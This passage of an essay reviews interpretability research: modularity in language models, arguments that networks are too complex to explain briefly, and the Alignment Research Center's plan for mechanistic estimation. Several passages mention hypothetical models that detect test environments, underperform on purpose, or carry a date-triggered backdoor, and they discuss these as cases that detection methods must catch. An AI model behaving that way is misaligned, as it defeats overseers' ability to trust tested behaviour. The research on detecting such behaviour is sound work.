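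How weights change may also matter. According to *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, modular goals led to modular structure when mutations multiplied the strength of an interaction by a random factor, but not when they added a random amount. Multiplication leaves a strength of zero unchanged, while addition keeps creating small unwanted interactions. This result may not apply to gradient descent, which also changes weights by adding or subtracting, because in a network with several layers the amount added to one weight depends on the sizes of others.

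Many training programs include weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. This resembles a connection cost but can have the opposite effect. Suppose two inputs carry the same signal and their weights must add up to 1. Using only one input gives a penalty of 1² = 1, while splitting the weight equally gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Weight decay therefore favours two weak connections over one strong one, whereas a penalty on the number of connections would favour the single connection.

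*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) provides evidence that modules can form in small networks, and attributes them to sparsity. The researchers trained networks on several rules for binary sequences, then kept only the parts that mattered most for a particular rule. These parts performed better on that rule than on the others. The pattern also appeared in a tiny transformer.

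Random sampling in SGD also adds noise to training, but this noise affects the weight updates. In the gene-network experiments, the noise affected the state from which a finished network had to reach the right pattern, so the two kinds of noise may have different effects.

### Modules in large language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) found signs of modularity in much larger models. The researchers tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, four domains that they associate with different networks in the human brain. For each task, they wrote pairs of similar prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", and estimated which neurons contributed most to the difference. The most important neurons for two tasks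 overlapped by an average of 12.9 per cent when the tasks were in the same domain and 3.0 per cent when they were in different domains.

The researchers then replaced the activity of a task's top neurons with the activity those neurons had on the alternative prompt. This reduced accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by 25.9 per cent on average, but by only 2.5 per cent in other domains. Disrupting the language neurons introduced grammatical errors but left reasoning largely intact.

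Training did not penalise these models for active neurons, so saving energy cannot explain the separation. Han and colleagues suggest that modules prevent interference between skills. To predict the next word of a detective novel, a model may have to parse a sentence, infer a motive and work out a bullet's path at the same time. If these skills relied on the same neurons, an update that improved one could damage another. The experiments are consistent with this explanation, but they examined finished models and did not test what caused the separation.

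Some of the overlap between tasks may exist before a model has learned anything. In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) applied the same method at every step of early training in a model with 410 million weights. Two of their tasks involved matching words such as "this" and "these" to regular and irregular nouns. These tasks shared 15 per cent of their top neurons when the weights were random, about 3.6 times Li and Li's baseline, and more than half after 80 steps of training. Training strengthened the pattern, but part of it came from the tasks and the untrained network. Han and colleagues also compared their models with GPT-2, an older model that could not do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 separated language from the other tasks but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other, which suggests that the finer divisions depend on what a model has learned.

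*Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divided the neurons of a model with 3 billion weights into 10, 15 or 20 groups. Language models then summarised the text that activated each group most strongly. The researchers matched every group to a recognisable subject or skill, such as programming, mathematics or writing. This is weaker evidence than Han's interventions provide, because a language model can often find a common theme in a set of texts even if the neurons they activate don't work together as a unit.

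Even Han's results do not establish near-decomposability in Simon's sense. They show which neurons matter for which tasks, but not how strongly the groups influence each other, and the groups for different kinds of reasoning lie in the same layers. The groups are also large. In the Llama model with 70 billion weights, the top 0.1 per cent is about 2,300 neurons. Finding the neurons that matter for arithmetic greatly narrows the search, but it does not explain how they add two numbers.

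## The case that learned systems are too complex for a short explanation

Even if training divides a network into modules, each module's workings may be too complicated to describe briefly. Pessimists give three independent reasons to expect this: capable networks have to store a great deal of detail about the world, they are enormous and densely connected, and there may be no quicker way to find out what they compute than to run every step.

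### Long lists of rules and facts

Playing tic-tac-toe well takes only three rules, but Lillicrap and Kording believe that the rules for playing Go well are "heavy tailed", which means that however many rules someone has learned, the rest still contain a lot of useful information. Suppose the best rule for a game adds 1 point to a player's strength, the second adds 1/2, the third adds 1/3, and so on. The first ten rules add 2.9 points, the next 90 add 2.3, and the next 900 add another 2.3. Each time a summary of the rules is made ten times longer, it adds about the same number of points again.

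Lillicrap and Kording expect broader abilities to be even harder to compress, because the world is full of peculiarities. They point out that adults know balloons are usually rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so a brain or a network has to store them separately. People can recognise roughly 30,000 categories of objects and may know megabytes of information about them. Lillicrap and Kording think short models can work where the world is simple, as with the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns.

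They also cite attempts to shrink networks that classify photographs. As of 2019, researchers could not readily compress these networks to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers. At 32 bits each, these numbers take up 400 kilobytes, about as much as the text of a novel. A person also could not read them as an explanation.

Go is a poor example of this argument. AlphaGo Zero mastered it from its short rules alone, so the network's skill cannot consist of facts about a complicated world. The hard part is working out what the rules imply. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this difficulty partly to the number of possible games, which they put at around 10^1,600 even counting only reasonably probable ones. But a game can have far more possibilities than that and still have a simple winning strategy. In one such game, two players start with two piles of a million coins each and take turns removing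 any number of coins from one pile. Whoever takes the last coin wins. There are more than 10^600,000 possible games, yet the second player can always win by copying each of the first player's moves in the other pile. The main evidence that Go has no such simple strategy is that people have searched for a long time without finding one.

An explanation that reproduces all of a language model's knowledge cannot be much shorter than the knowledge itself. But if that knowledge consists of many separate facts, someone could understand how the model looks up a fact without learning all of them, just as a librarian can explain a catalogue without having read the books. A larger number of facts does not have to make the mechanism that uses them more complicated.

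Lillicrap and Kording set a higher standard for understanding. They want a language in which a programmer could write a powerful vision or Go network without training it. By that standard, nobody would understand a network whose mechanism is clear if the facts it relies on have to come from data. They do not rule out that people will one day understand such networks, but if it is impossible, they suggest trying to prove that.

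### A terabyte of weights and a paragraph of text

In the AI Frontiers article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that neural networks are too complex for a short explanation. They regard networks as complex systems, in which countless weak, nonlinear connections link a huge number of parts. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by following individual molecules, and few psychologists try to explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Drivers often cannot say why they chose one parking space over the next, because too many small influences played a part.

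The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could explain its behaviour in about a paragraph, which would take up less than a kilobyte, a billion times less than the weights. If this were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have made the model much smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago.

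Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, turns this idea into a proof by contradiction. If human-readable rules could completely describe a language model, they would amount to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that applied if-then rules gathered from human experts. But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so no such rules can exist.

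The expert systems that people wrote were weak, but that does not show that every possible set of rules is weak. A better set might be far longer, or people might find it only by studying a trained network. Cheng argues that the obstacle is the discreteness of rules, not their length, because the quantities in a network vary continuously and all influence each other. Yet networks run on digital computers, which store each weight as a finite string of bits and process it by discrete rules. A complete set of rules therefore exists, though how short and readable it can be remains an open question.

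A short description also may not provide a smaller model that is practical to use, because the description may take as long to run as AlphaGo Zero's training program.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity serves to handle unusual cases that no simple rule covers. They worry that a compressed explanation would leave out these cases, which are often where the safety risks lie.

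Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a version of this claim. Let f be the function that a network computes, g a function offered as an explanation of it, and K the length of the shortest program that computes a given function. If K(g) is smaller than K(f), then g must differ from f on at least one input. Otherwise the shortest program for g would also compute f, and K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

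The theorem does not establish how many inputs g gets wrong or whether those errors matter. Even in the worst case, a function whose yes-or-no answers are random, an account that lists 60 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest is wrong for only about 20 per cent of inputs. (Rao also states a theorem that puts the error at 25 per cent or more for nearly all shorter accounts of such a function, but this example contradicts it.) But a low error rate may not be good enough. If a chatbot answers a billion questions a day, an explanation that predicts its behaviour correctly 99.99 per cent of the time is still wrong 100,000 times a day.

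Researchers usually try to explain one behaviour at a time, whereas the comparison between a terabyte and a paragraph assumes that an explanation has to cover the whole network. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), researchers in mechanistic interpretability assume that an algorithm simpler than the full network can explain a behaviour, and that a small part of the network carries it out. In support, the paper cites studies suggesting that only a fraction of a network's neurons and connections are critical to its performance. These studies make it more plausible that a small part is enough, but they do not show that people can understand that part.

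A narrower question can have a much shorter answer. Rao considers functions with d inputs between 0 and 1, whose output changes by at most L per unit of distance. To predict the output everywhere to within an error of δ, a simple table needs on the order of (L/δ)^d entries, which is about 10 billion for ten inputs, L = 1 and δ = 0.1. To predict it only within a distance of 0.1 from one particular input, a single entry is enough. A single number explains very little, but Cheng also accepts that partial explanations are valuable, especially if they cover the most dangerous blind spots.

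Some narrow questions may still involve much of the network. To explain when a model refuses dangerous requests, researchers have to find everything that can affect a refusal, including oddly worded prompts. Hendrycks and Hiscott give an example from 2023, when DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the parts of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, that carried out one task. Those parts performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so other parts of the model were probably involved too. Their list of failures also includes disappointing results from sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activity into simpler features. These failures show that the work has been hard so far, but they don't show that it is impossible.

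### Computations without a shortcut

Israeli and Goldenfeld explain in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that anyone who wants to know the state of a computationally irreducible process after a million steps has to calculate all million. Rule 90 has a simple formula, so it is reducible. Rule 30 looks irreducible, but as of 2019 no one had proved it. Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram announces 30000 in prizes in rule 30 contest* lists three prize problems, including the related question of whether the effort of finding the nth cell in the centre column must grow at least in proportion to n.

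Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), argues that training works by finding irreducible processes that happen to give the right results. He built several very simple learning systems to see what goes on inside them. In one, each row of black and white cells determines the next, as in Rule 30, but every position in the grid can use either of two rules:

- Under rule 4, a cell is black only if the cell directly above it is black and that cell's two neighbours are white.
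- Under rule 146, a cell is black if all three cells above it are black, or if only the left one or only the right one is.

The choice of rule at each position corresponds to a network's weights. The pattern starts from a single black cell in the top row, and the goal is for it to disappear after exactly 50 steps. Each training step switches the rule at one random position, runs the pattern again, and keeps the change unless the lifetime has moved further from 50.

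A person can easily solve this task by hand. If every position uses rule 4, the black cell repeats straight down forever. Using rule 146 at one position in that column turns the cell there white and ends the pattern, so the person only has to choose the right row. Random changes normally miss this solution. They reach a lifetime of 50, but most of the patterns they produce are irregular and seem to die out at the right moment by chance.

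Wolfram compares training to building a wall from stones that are lying around. The wall's pattern has no deeper explanation than which stones were available and how they fitted together. Similarly, one can trace every step of a learned computation without finding a general reason why it gives the right answer. He suspects that requiring networks to be understandable would make them much less powerful. The grids he designed for logical functions using standard engineering methods were easy to follow, but considerably larger than those found through random changes.

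The disorder depends partly on how the search works. In a similar task with a lifetime of 30 and different rules, Wolfram tested every possible single change at each step and made the best one, a method closer to gradient descent. Starting from a uniform grid, he found a slow but orderly solution this way. But the method quickly got stuck when the task was to learn a numerical function.

The evidence for irreducibility is also indirect. Wolfram judges whether a grid contains a recognisable mechanism mainly by looking at pictures, and he has not proved that the grid's computation has no shortcut. A pattern can look random and still have a simple explanation that nobody has noticed.

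### More order under stricter goals

Wolfram's later experiments on evolution produced more orderly results. In *What's Special about Life?* (Wolfram, 2025), he used cells of four possible colours and a single rule for the whole pattern. The rule is a table of 64 entries, one for each combination of colours in three neighbouring cells, and a mutation changes one entry. In the first example, the goal was to produce three equal blocks of red, blue and yellow after 50 steps.

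One run reached this goal after about 4,000 mutations. Its early patterns were highly irregular, but the final one was almost completely simple. Wolfram also measured the patterns' size after compressing them with ordinary software. On average, this size rose at first and then fell, while the number of errors kept falling. Many of the evolved patterns combined repeated motifs and partly independent regions with patches of disorder. He calls such behaviour "mechanoidal" because small mechanisms are visible in it.

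How much disorder remained depended on the goal. Patterns that evolved to live for exactly 50 steps were still mostly messy, and Wolfram suspects this goal is too lenient to remove the disorder. When the goal was equal amounts of all four colours, most solutions stopped working if he changed the colour of a single cell. He then evolved solutions that had to keep working after such changes, and the ones that met the goal exactly tended to look simple.

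The main task in the 2024 experiments therefore leaves a lot of disorder, so it is a poor guide to learned systems in general. But the later results do not show that language models are orderly. Wolfram expects visible mechanisms when a goal is computationally simple and evolution has had enough time to reach it. Predicting human writing is not obviously a simple goal, and training ends long before a model's predictions are perfect.

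### Questions that do have a shortcut

Irreducibility prevents shortcuts to a system's exact state, but people often need only a rough answer. To test whether rough answers are easier to get, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for simplified versions of all 256 cellular automata of the same type as Rule 30.

Rule 146, one of the two rules in Wolfram's grid, produces seemingly random patterns when every cell follows it. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of three cells and looked only at every third step. They counted a block as black if all three of its cells were black, and as white otherwise. The blocks then follow rule 128, in which a block is black only if all three blocks above it are black. A stretch of ten black blocks with white blocks on both sides loses one block from each end every three steps, so it disappears after 15 steps, whatever the irregular pattern around it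 looks like.

This shortcut is exact. A block's state after three steps depends on only nine cells, which can form 512 patterns. Checking all of them proves that the simpler rule holds for every possible starting row.

Nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible, so Israeli and Goldenfeld also examined rule 110, the only one of the 256 that they knew to be irreducible. They found that the sequence white, black, white, black, white can never appear after the first row, whatever the starting row. This prediction is modest, but it holds even though nobody can predict the system's exact state without running it. They found simplified versions of 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 30 was one of the exceptions, and they do not know whether a search with more computing power would succeed.

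*The limited upside of interpretability*, a post on an online forum, argues that an advanced AI and its environment will probably form an irreducible system, so the most efficient way to predict what the AI will do would be to run it in that exact environment. A commenter named Erik replied that nobody can predict AlphaZero's moves without running it, but anyone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. Researchers might similarly discover that a system checks whether it is still in a test environment, even if they can't predict its every action. The post acknowledges that simplified models can make reliable predictions, but says these will probably be limited in scope.

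A shortcut for predicting a neural network's output on a single input would not help much, because running the network once takes little compute. People more often want to know whether the network would ever do something dangerous, which depends on its behavior across all possible inputs. Showing that individual runs are irreducible does not settle whether that question has a shortcut, as rule 110 illustrates.

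Wolfram thinks that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", where simple laws hold. He is unsure whether the pockets in learning systems will concern anything people want to know, and he does not expect a traditional mathematical science of machine learning. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) takes the opposite view and expects mechanistic interpretability to supply discoveries for a theory of deep learning to explain.

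### High-level descriptions in unusual cases

Hendrycks and Hiscott still want to understand networks, and recommend working from the top down with representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual neurons or circuits. Researchers can identify a pattern that corresponds to a characteristic such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress it. Hendrycks and colleagues have used the method to make models more honest and harder to attack. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers. They conclude that studying the parts on their own reveals less than studying how they are organised.

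Proposals like this often appeal to the physics of gases. Lillicrap and Kording reject the comparison for brains performing complex tasks, because brain cells, unlike molecules, may each be unique and keep a long memory. Differences between molecules average out, so in a container with 10^22 molecules, chance fluctuations change the pressure by only about one part in 10^11. There is no similar reason to expect differences between brain cells to average out. The same concern applies to a trained network, in which each weight has its own learned value.

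Lillicrap and Kording also argue that a short high-level model could not perform a complex task, because it would lack the necessary knowledge of the world. This argument applies only to a description that has to perform the network's task, and does not rule out a short description that predicts one thing, such as whether the network is lying. Lillicrap and Kording accept that simplified models could usefully predict eye movements.

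Their point about averaging is a bigger problem for representation engineering. Researchers identify a pattern from a limited set of examples, and it may not mean the same thing in other examples. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a single neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but responded most strongly to other kinds in a different collection of text. Patterns across many neurons could mislead researchers in the same way. Similarly, a model that still behaves normally in most situations after losing a layer may behave differently in rare ones.

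A high-level description can therefore miss the same edge cases as a short mechanistic one, and Hendrycks and Hiscott give those cases as their reason for distrusting compression. For rule 146, checking 512 patterns was enough to prove that the simplified description never fails. But a language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5,000 possible inputs, too many to test. A guarantee for unusual inputs would have to come from the structure of the network.

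## The case that explanations can be found alongside training

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, want to use a network's structure to guarantee how it will behave on unusual inputs. They accept that people may never be able to read a full explanation of a large network, so they want a program to use the explanation instead. They are optimistic because training is a search, and a computer with enough power to find a network may also have enough to find an explanation of it.

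### What it costs to search for an explanation

Paul Christiano, now ARC's executive director, set out the argument in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (ARC, 2022). He assumes that researchers have defined "explanation" precisely enough for a program to score any candidate, which nobody has managed in general. With such a definition, finding an explanation would be a search problem, like finding weights with a low loss.

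The simplest hope is that an explanation of a network's behavior is no longer than the network itself. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so an explanation of why "happy" and "smile" tend to occur together in its output would then contain at most 175 billion numbers.

Christiano starts with exhaustive search, which tries every setting of the weights until one works. If the weights take up 20 bits, there are about a million settings. There are also about a million possible explanations that are 20 bits long, so trying them all takes no longer than trying all the weights, if scoring an explanation takes about as long as testing a network.

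Local search makes small random changes to the weights and keeps those that lower the loss. The argument requires that, at every step, a good explanation of the current network can be adapted to the next one with a change no larger than the change to the network. If the training program tried 1,000 changes before one helped, about 1,000 tries should also be enough to repair the explanation. A short explanation of the finished network would not be enough, because small steps might not lead to it. Selection cannot find parity functions, for example, even though they have short descriptions. Staircase functions are more hopeful, because the explanation could gain each term when the network learns it.

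Christiano has no separate argument for gradient descent, but he thinks a method that works for local search could very plausibly be extended to it.

He also gives an example in which the simplest hope fails. In the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a square grid, each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to describe, but the only explanation for a correlation between certain cells might be the behaviour of a particular 250-cell pattern, which can take more.

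Christiano's solution is to count the compute needed to run the system as well as to find it. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can cause a large correlation only if they often form by chance in a random starting grid. A search that simulates as many random cells as the system does will therefore find gliders too. The revised claim is that finding an explanation takes no more compute than finding and running the model. Christiano calls this plausible and says ARC has found no clear counterexample, but he has not proved it.

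The explanation must also be specific enough to be useful. Suppose a model predicts that a smiling face will appear on a security camera. The model may be predicting that a person will stand there or that someone will tamper with the camera. An explanation that fits both cases is useless for safety. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives reasons to think that two quite different mechanisms could, in theory, be impossible to tell apart in a reasonable time.

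### Two bets with different odds

Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, divides the plan into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, meaning one that lets people approximately predict an experiment's result by analysing how the system works. He considers this very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He thinks this is less likely than not, and gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

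Christiano's evidence for both bets comes from mathematics and physics. When billiard balls in a simulation collect on one side of the table, or a search program succeeds far more often than expected, people have almost always been able to work out why. They found and explained these phenomena by hand, and Christiano hopes that gradient descent can likewise be used to explain what it has found.

This record supports the first bet better than the second. It shows that people can explain the kinds of things people discover, but it doesn't show how the effort of explaining grows when a computer makes the discovery by adjusting a trillion weights.

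### Coincidences that need a reason

The first bet extends the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle, which holds that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* illustrates this with pi. Mathematicians believe, without a proof, that each digit makes up 10 per cent of pi's decimals in the long run. If the digit 3 turned out to make up 11 per cent, they would expect to find out why.

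The reason can be a rough calculation rather than a proof. One such calculation suggests that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near a million, about one number in 14 is prime. If primes were scattered at random, about one number in 190 would begin such a pair, and this share shrinks slowly enough for larger numbers that the pairs would never run out.

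Some coincidences happen for no reason. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, points out that 10 bits can specify about 1,000 possible coincidences. If each has a 1 per cent chance of occurring, about ten should occur by luck.

To make the principle testable, ARC stated a version for reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Take a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) such inputs, and in a random circuit each has roughly a 1 in 2^n chance of producing such an output. The probability that none does is therefore about

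(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

For n = 10, about a million inputs each have a 1 in 1,024 chance, so the probability that all of them miss is about 1 in 10^445. But a circuit that flips every bit has the property, because it turns final zeros into ones.

ARC conjectures that a fast program can check such reasons. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short text must make the program accept the circuit. For 99 per cent of random circuits, no text may make it accept. If the conjecture required 100 per cent, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The 1 per cent allows for arguments that are convincing without being proofs.

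Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They needed random networks that give nearly independent outputs for different inputs, so that a pattern across many inputs would be a coincidence. Deep, wide networks with the tanh activation function meet this requirement, but ordinary ReLU networks do not, because their outputs for different inputs become more alike with each layer. Dunbar and Aaronson do not say whether they believe the conjecture. They write that if it is true, that would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure in a network. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models. ARC says that a counterexample might make it change its research direction.

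### Estimates that do not rely on samples

To find out how a network behaves on average, engineers normally run it on random inputs and average the results. A mechanistic estimate is a prediction of the same average that a program calculates from the network's structure. For example, take a circuit that computes

(x1 and x2) and (x2 and x3)

where each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time. If the two brackets were independent, the circuit would output 1 in a sixteenth of cases. The correct answer is an eighth, because x2 appears in both. An explanation, in ARC's sense, supplies this kind of information, and the estimator uses it to correct its calculation.

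ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that untested cases resemble tested ones. Suppose there is reason to expect a network's average output to be 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, out of a billion possible inputs. Under ARC's rule, the estimate may rise only to 100 in a billion, whereas sampling would put the average close to 1. Raising the estimate to 1 requires an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

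This caution matters if a network behaves differently when it is not being tested. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests with random inputs may never reveal this, but the weights must contain whatever detects the date.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) turns the goal into a standard called the matching sampling principle. Every network architecture should have an estimator, and every setting of the weights should have an explanation at most about as long as the list of weights. Given the explanation, the estimator should work mechanistically and be at least as accurate as the average of N random runs, in about the same time or less. An explanation that just stated the answer could meet these requirements, so ARC also requires the estimator to do well, on average, on randomly chosen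 questions about the network.

Sampling works on any system, and a calculation might always be able to keep up with it, even when the system's behaviour is due to chance. ARC imagines a circuit with 100 input bits of which only the first ten matter. By pure chance, it outputs 1 for 49 per cent of the 1,024 combinations of those ten bits. Given an explanation that only ten bits matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 cases and get the exact answer. Sampling takes about 10,000 runs just to distinguish 49 per cent from 50.

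The advantage is much larger for rare events. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling the disaster directly takes about 10^18 runs. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each condition separately with about a million runs and multiply the results.

Under a further version of the principle, "train and explain", every training program should have an explaining program that finds the explanation in about the same time or less. The explaining program runs alongside training and updates the explanation as the weights change. If it took exactly as long as training, producing a network would take twice as much computation, which ARC considers a small burden for avoiding a catastrophe.

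The explaining program also needs a way to compare candidate explanations. In 2024, ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposed a score with two parts:

total surprise = bits needed to state the explanation + bits of surprise that remain once it is given

An event with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits of surprise. In ARC's example, a circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. If each output were a coin toss, this would carry 256 bits of surprise. Listing the 256 outputs removes the surprise but takes 256 bits to write down, so it explains nothing. The best explanation uses the circuit's structure to reduce the total, the explanation's length plus the remaining surprise, to 23 bits.

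### Random networks

ARC's main result so far concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied fully connected networks with random weights, whose inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The task is to calculate a particular network's average output from its weights.

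With a single hidden layer, this is easy. A unit's weighted sum of normal inputs is itself normal, with a standard deviation s equal to the square root of the sum of its squared weights. ReLU replaces the negative half with zeros, which gives

average of ReLU = s / √(2π) ≈ 0.4 × s

Suppose unit A has weights 3 and 4, so s = √(9 + 16) = 5, and unit B has weights 0.8 and −0.6, so s = 1. Their average outputs are about 2.0 and 0.4. If the network outputs A − 2B, its average output is about 2.0 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.2. Estimating this average by sampling would take about 100,000 runs to get within about 0.01 of the true value.

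The second layer is harder because its inputs have passed through ReLU and no longer follow a normal distribution. They also depend on each other, since units in the first layer share inputs. In a wide network, each unit adds up hundreds of these inputs, so its sum is still nearly normal. Wu and colleagues describe the remaining deviations with cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones describe how much each value varies and how pairs vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from it. The program starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, using a polynomial to approximate the activation function.

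If the program tracks cumulants up to order K in a network with n units per layer, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K. For 256 units and K = 2, ignoring constant factors, the error is about 1/65,000, about the same as from averaging 65,000 runs. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best method needs about n times less computation than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but experiments with ReLU, GELU and tanh gave similar results.

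They tested the method on networks with 256 units per layer, and used about 17 billion samples to determine the correct answers. The best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight layers, the best versions did worse than sampling when tracking cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC has not optimised the code.

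The results were more striking for rare events. The researchers changed the last activation function so that the output was 1 only when a value exceeded 3. Using as much computation as 5,695 runs, the method estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30 per cent. An event that rare would most likely not occur even once in 5,695 runs.

The result is strong evidence that calculation can beat sampling on a problem where sampling is the standard method. But it doesn't support Christiano's second bet, because a random network contains no learned structure, so its explanation can be empty and nothing had to be found.

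### From random networks to trained ones

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) compares the plan to a proof by induction, which shows that a claim holds for a first case and that if it holds for any case, it also holds for the next. Every network starts with random weights, so the random-network result is part of the base case. The inductive step would be a method for adapting a good estimator for the network after any number of training steps to the network after one more.

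Training breaks the assumptions behind the existing estimator. In a random network, the low-order cumulants matter most. But gradient descent can create a high-order dependence among many units that strongly affects the output, and the estimator would leave it out. ARC wants to give the estimator "advice" about which dependences to track, and to update the advice with every training step. Another idea is to treat the weights as partly structured and partly random, so that the advice describes the structured part and the existing estimator handles the random part.

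By the end of 2025, ARC had a partial solution for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the output weights. Wu and colleagues trained a network with 8 units per layer to imitate a random one with 16, estimating the loss mechanistically instead of by sampling. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than SGD. They suspect the estimates became less reliable once the weights were no longer random.

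Nobody at ARC has completed the inductive step, even for a small example. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which ARC published in June 2026, says that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". That month, ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* described trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models" and invited outsiders to improve the methods for random networks with eight hidden layers. Christiano wrote later in 2026 that explaining the AlgZoo models, a set of very small trained networks, would be a huge milestone. He also expects that if the plan fails, ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

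### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become sceptical. In 2025 he set out his objections in a series of posts that ARC lists on its website. He gave the full plan almost no chance of success.

Matolcsi doubts the no-coincidence principle itself. His example is the Hadamard conjecture, which is that for every size divisible by four, there is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe this, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple reason for it. ARC therefore has to expect, by its principle, that either the conjecture is false or people have missed the reason.

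Matolcsi's main worry is about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so an explanation of the model has to accept the pairing as a brute fact. But if an explanation may accept brute facts, it could also accept "the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to", which is the claim ARC wants to examine. Matolcsi sees no principled way to decide which brute facts to allow.

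The opposite mistake is to explain too much. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search for the best explanation might derive Newton's theory, which the model does not use, and run out of computing time before it reaches anything relevant to deception. Matolcsi believed ARC had no method for deciding where to spend its effort.

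Christiano replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now intends to explain everything about a purely computational system, such as a chess program playing another chess program. It should be able to calculate how much losing a queen reduces a program's chance of winning, instead of accepting a queen's value as a fact of experience. ARC allows brute facts only about data from the outside world, and the explaining program should favor simple ones, such as "Obama follows Barack." The claim "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model, so the program would not adopt it.

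He also thinks that ARC no longer has to decide what to explain. A network with a trillion weights would get a single explanation of about a trillion numbers, covering all the structure that training put there. The estimator would handle unstructured details by using more computing time.

These replies clarify the plan but also raise the standard it must meet. Matolcsi worried about which parts of a network to explain, and ARC now proposes to explain all the learned structure. Even if that works for purely computational systems, the Hadamard problem and the difficulty of separating facts about the data from facts about the model will remain. Christiano says that ARC could test the separation fairly quickly at that point but has not made it a priority.

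### Explanations that no person can read

ARC would accept an explanation with a trillion numbers, even though it would be no easier to read than the network. This sets ARC's plan apart from most interpretability research and means that some of the pessimists' arguments do not apply to it. Hendrycks and Hiscott, for example, doubt that a paragraph can explain a terabyte of weights, but ARC does not need an explanation that short.

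People would get answers to precisely stated questions. Christiano gives the example of a chess program in the discussion below his 2026 essay. The estimator should predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. If the program had learned to play badly in certain situations, its estimated chance of winning would drop in those situations, because an explanation of its success has to include whatever makes it try to win. The estimator would never explicitly report that the program is not trying.

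Safety questions would take the same form. People could ask how likely an investigation of some incident would be to uncover something terrible, and watch for a sudden rise in the estimate. They would have to state the question mathematically. This approach also leaves out harm that no investigation would detect, and Christiano acknowledges that such cases will require further philosophical work.

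### Backdoors that training did not find

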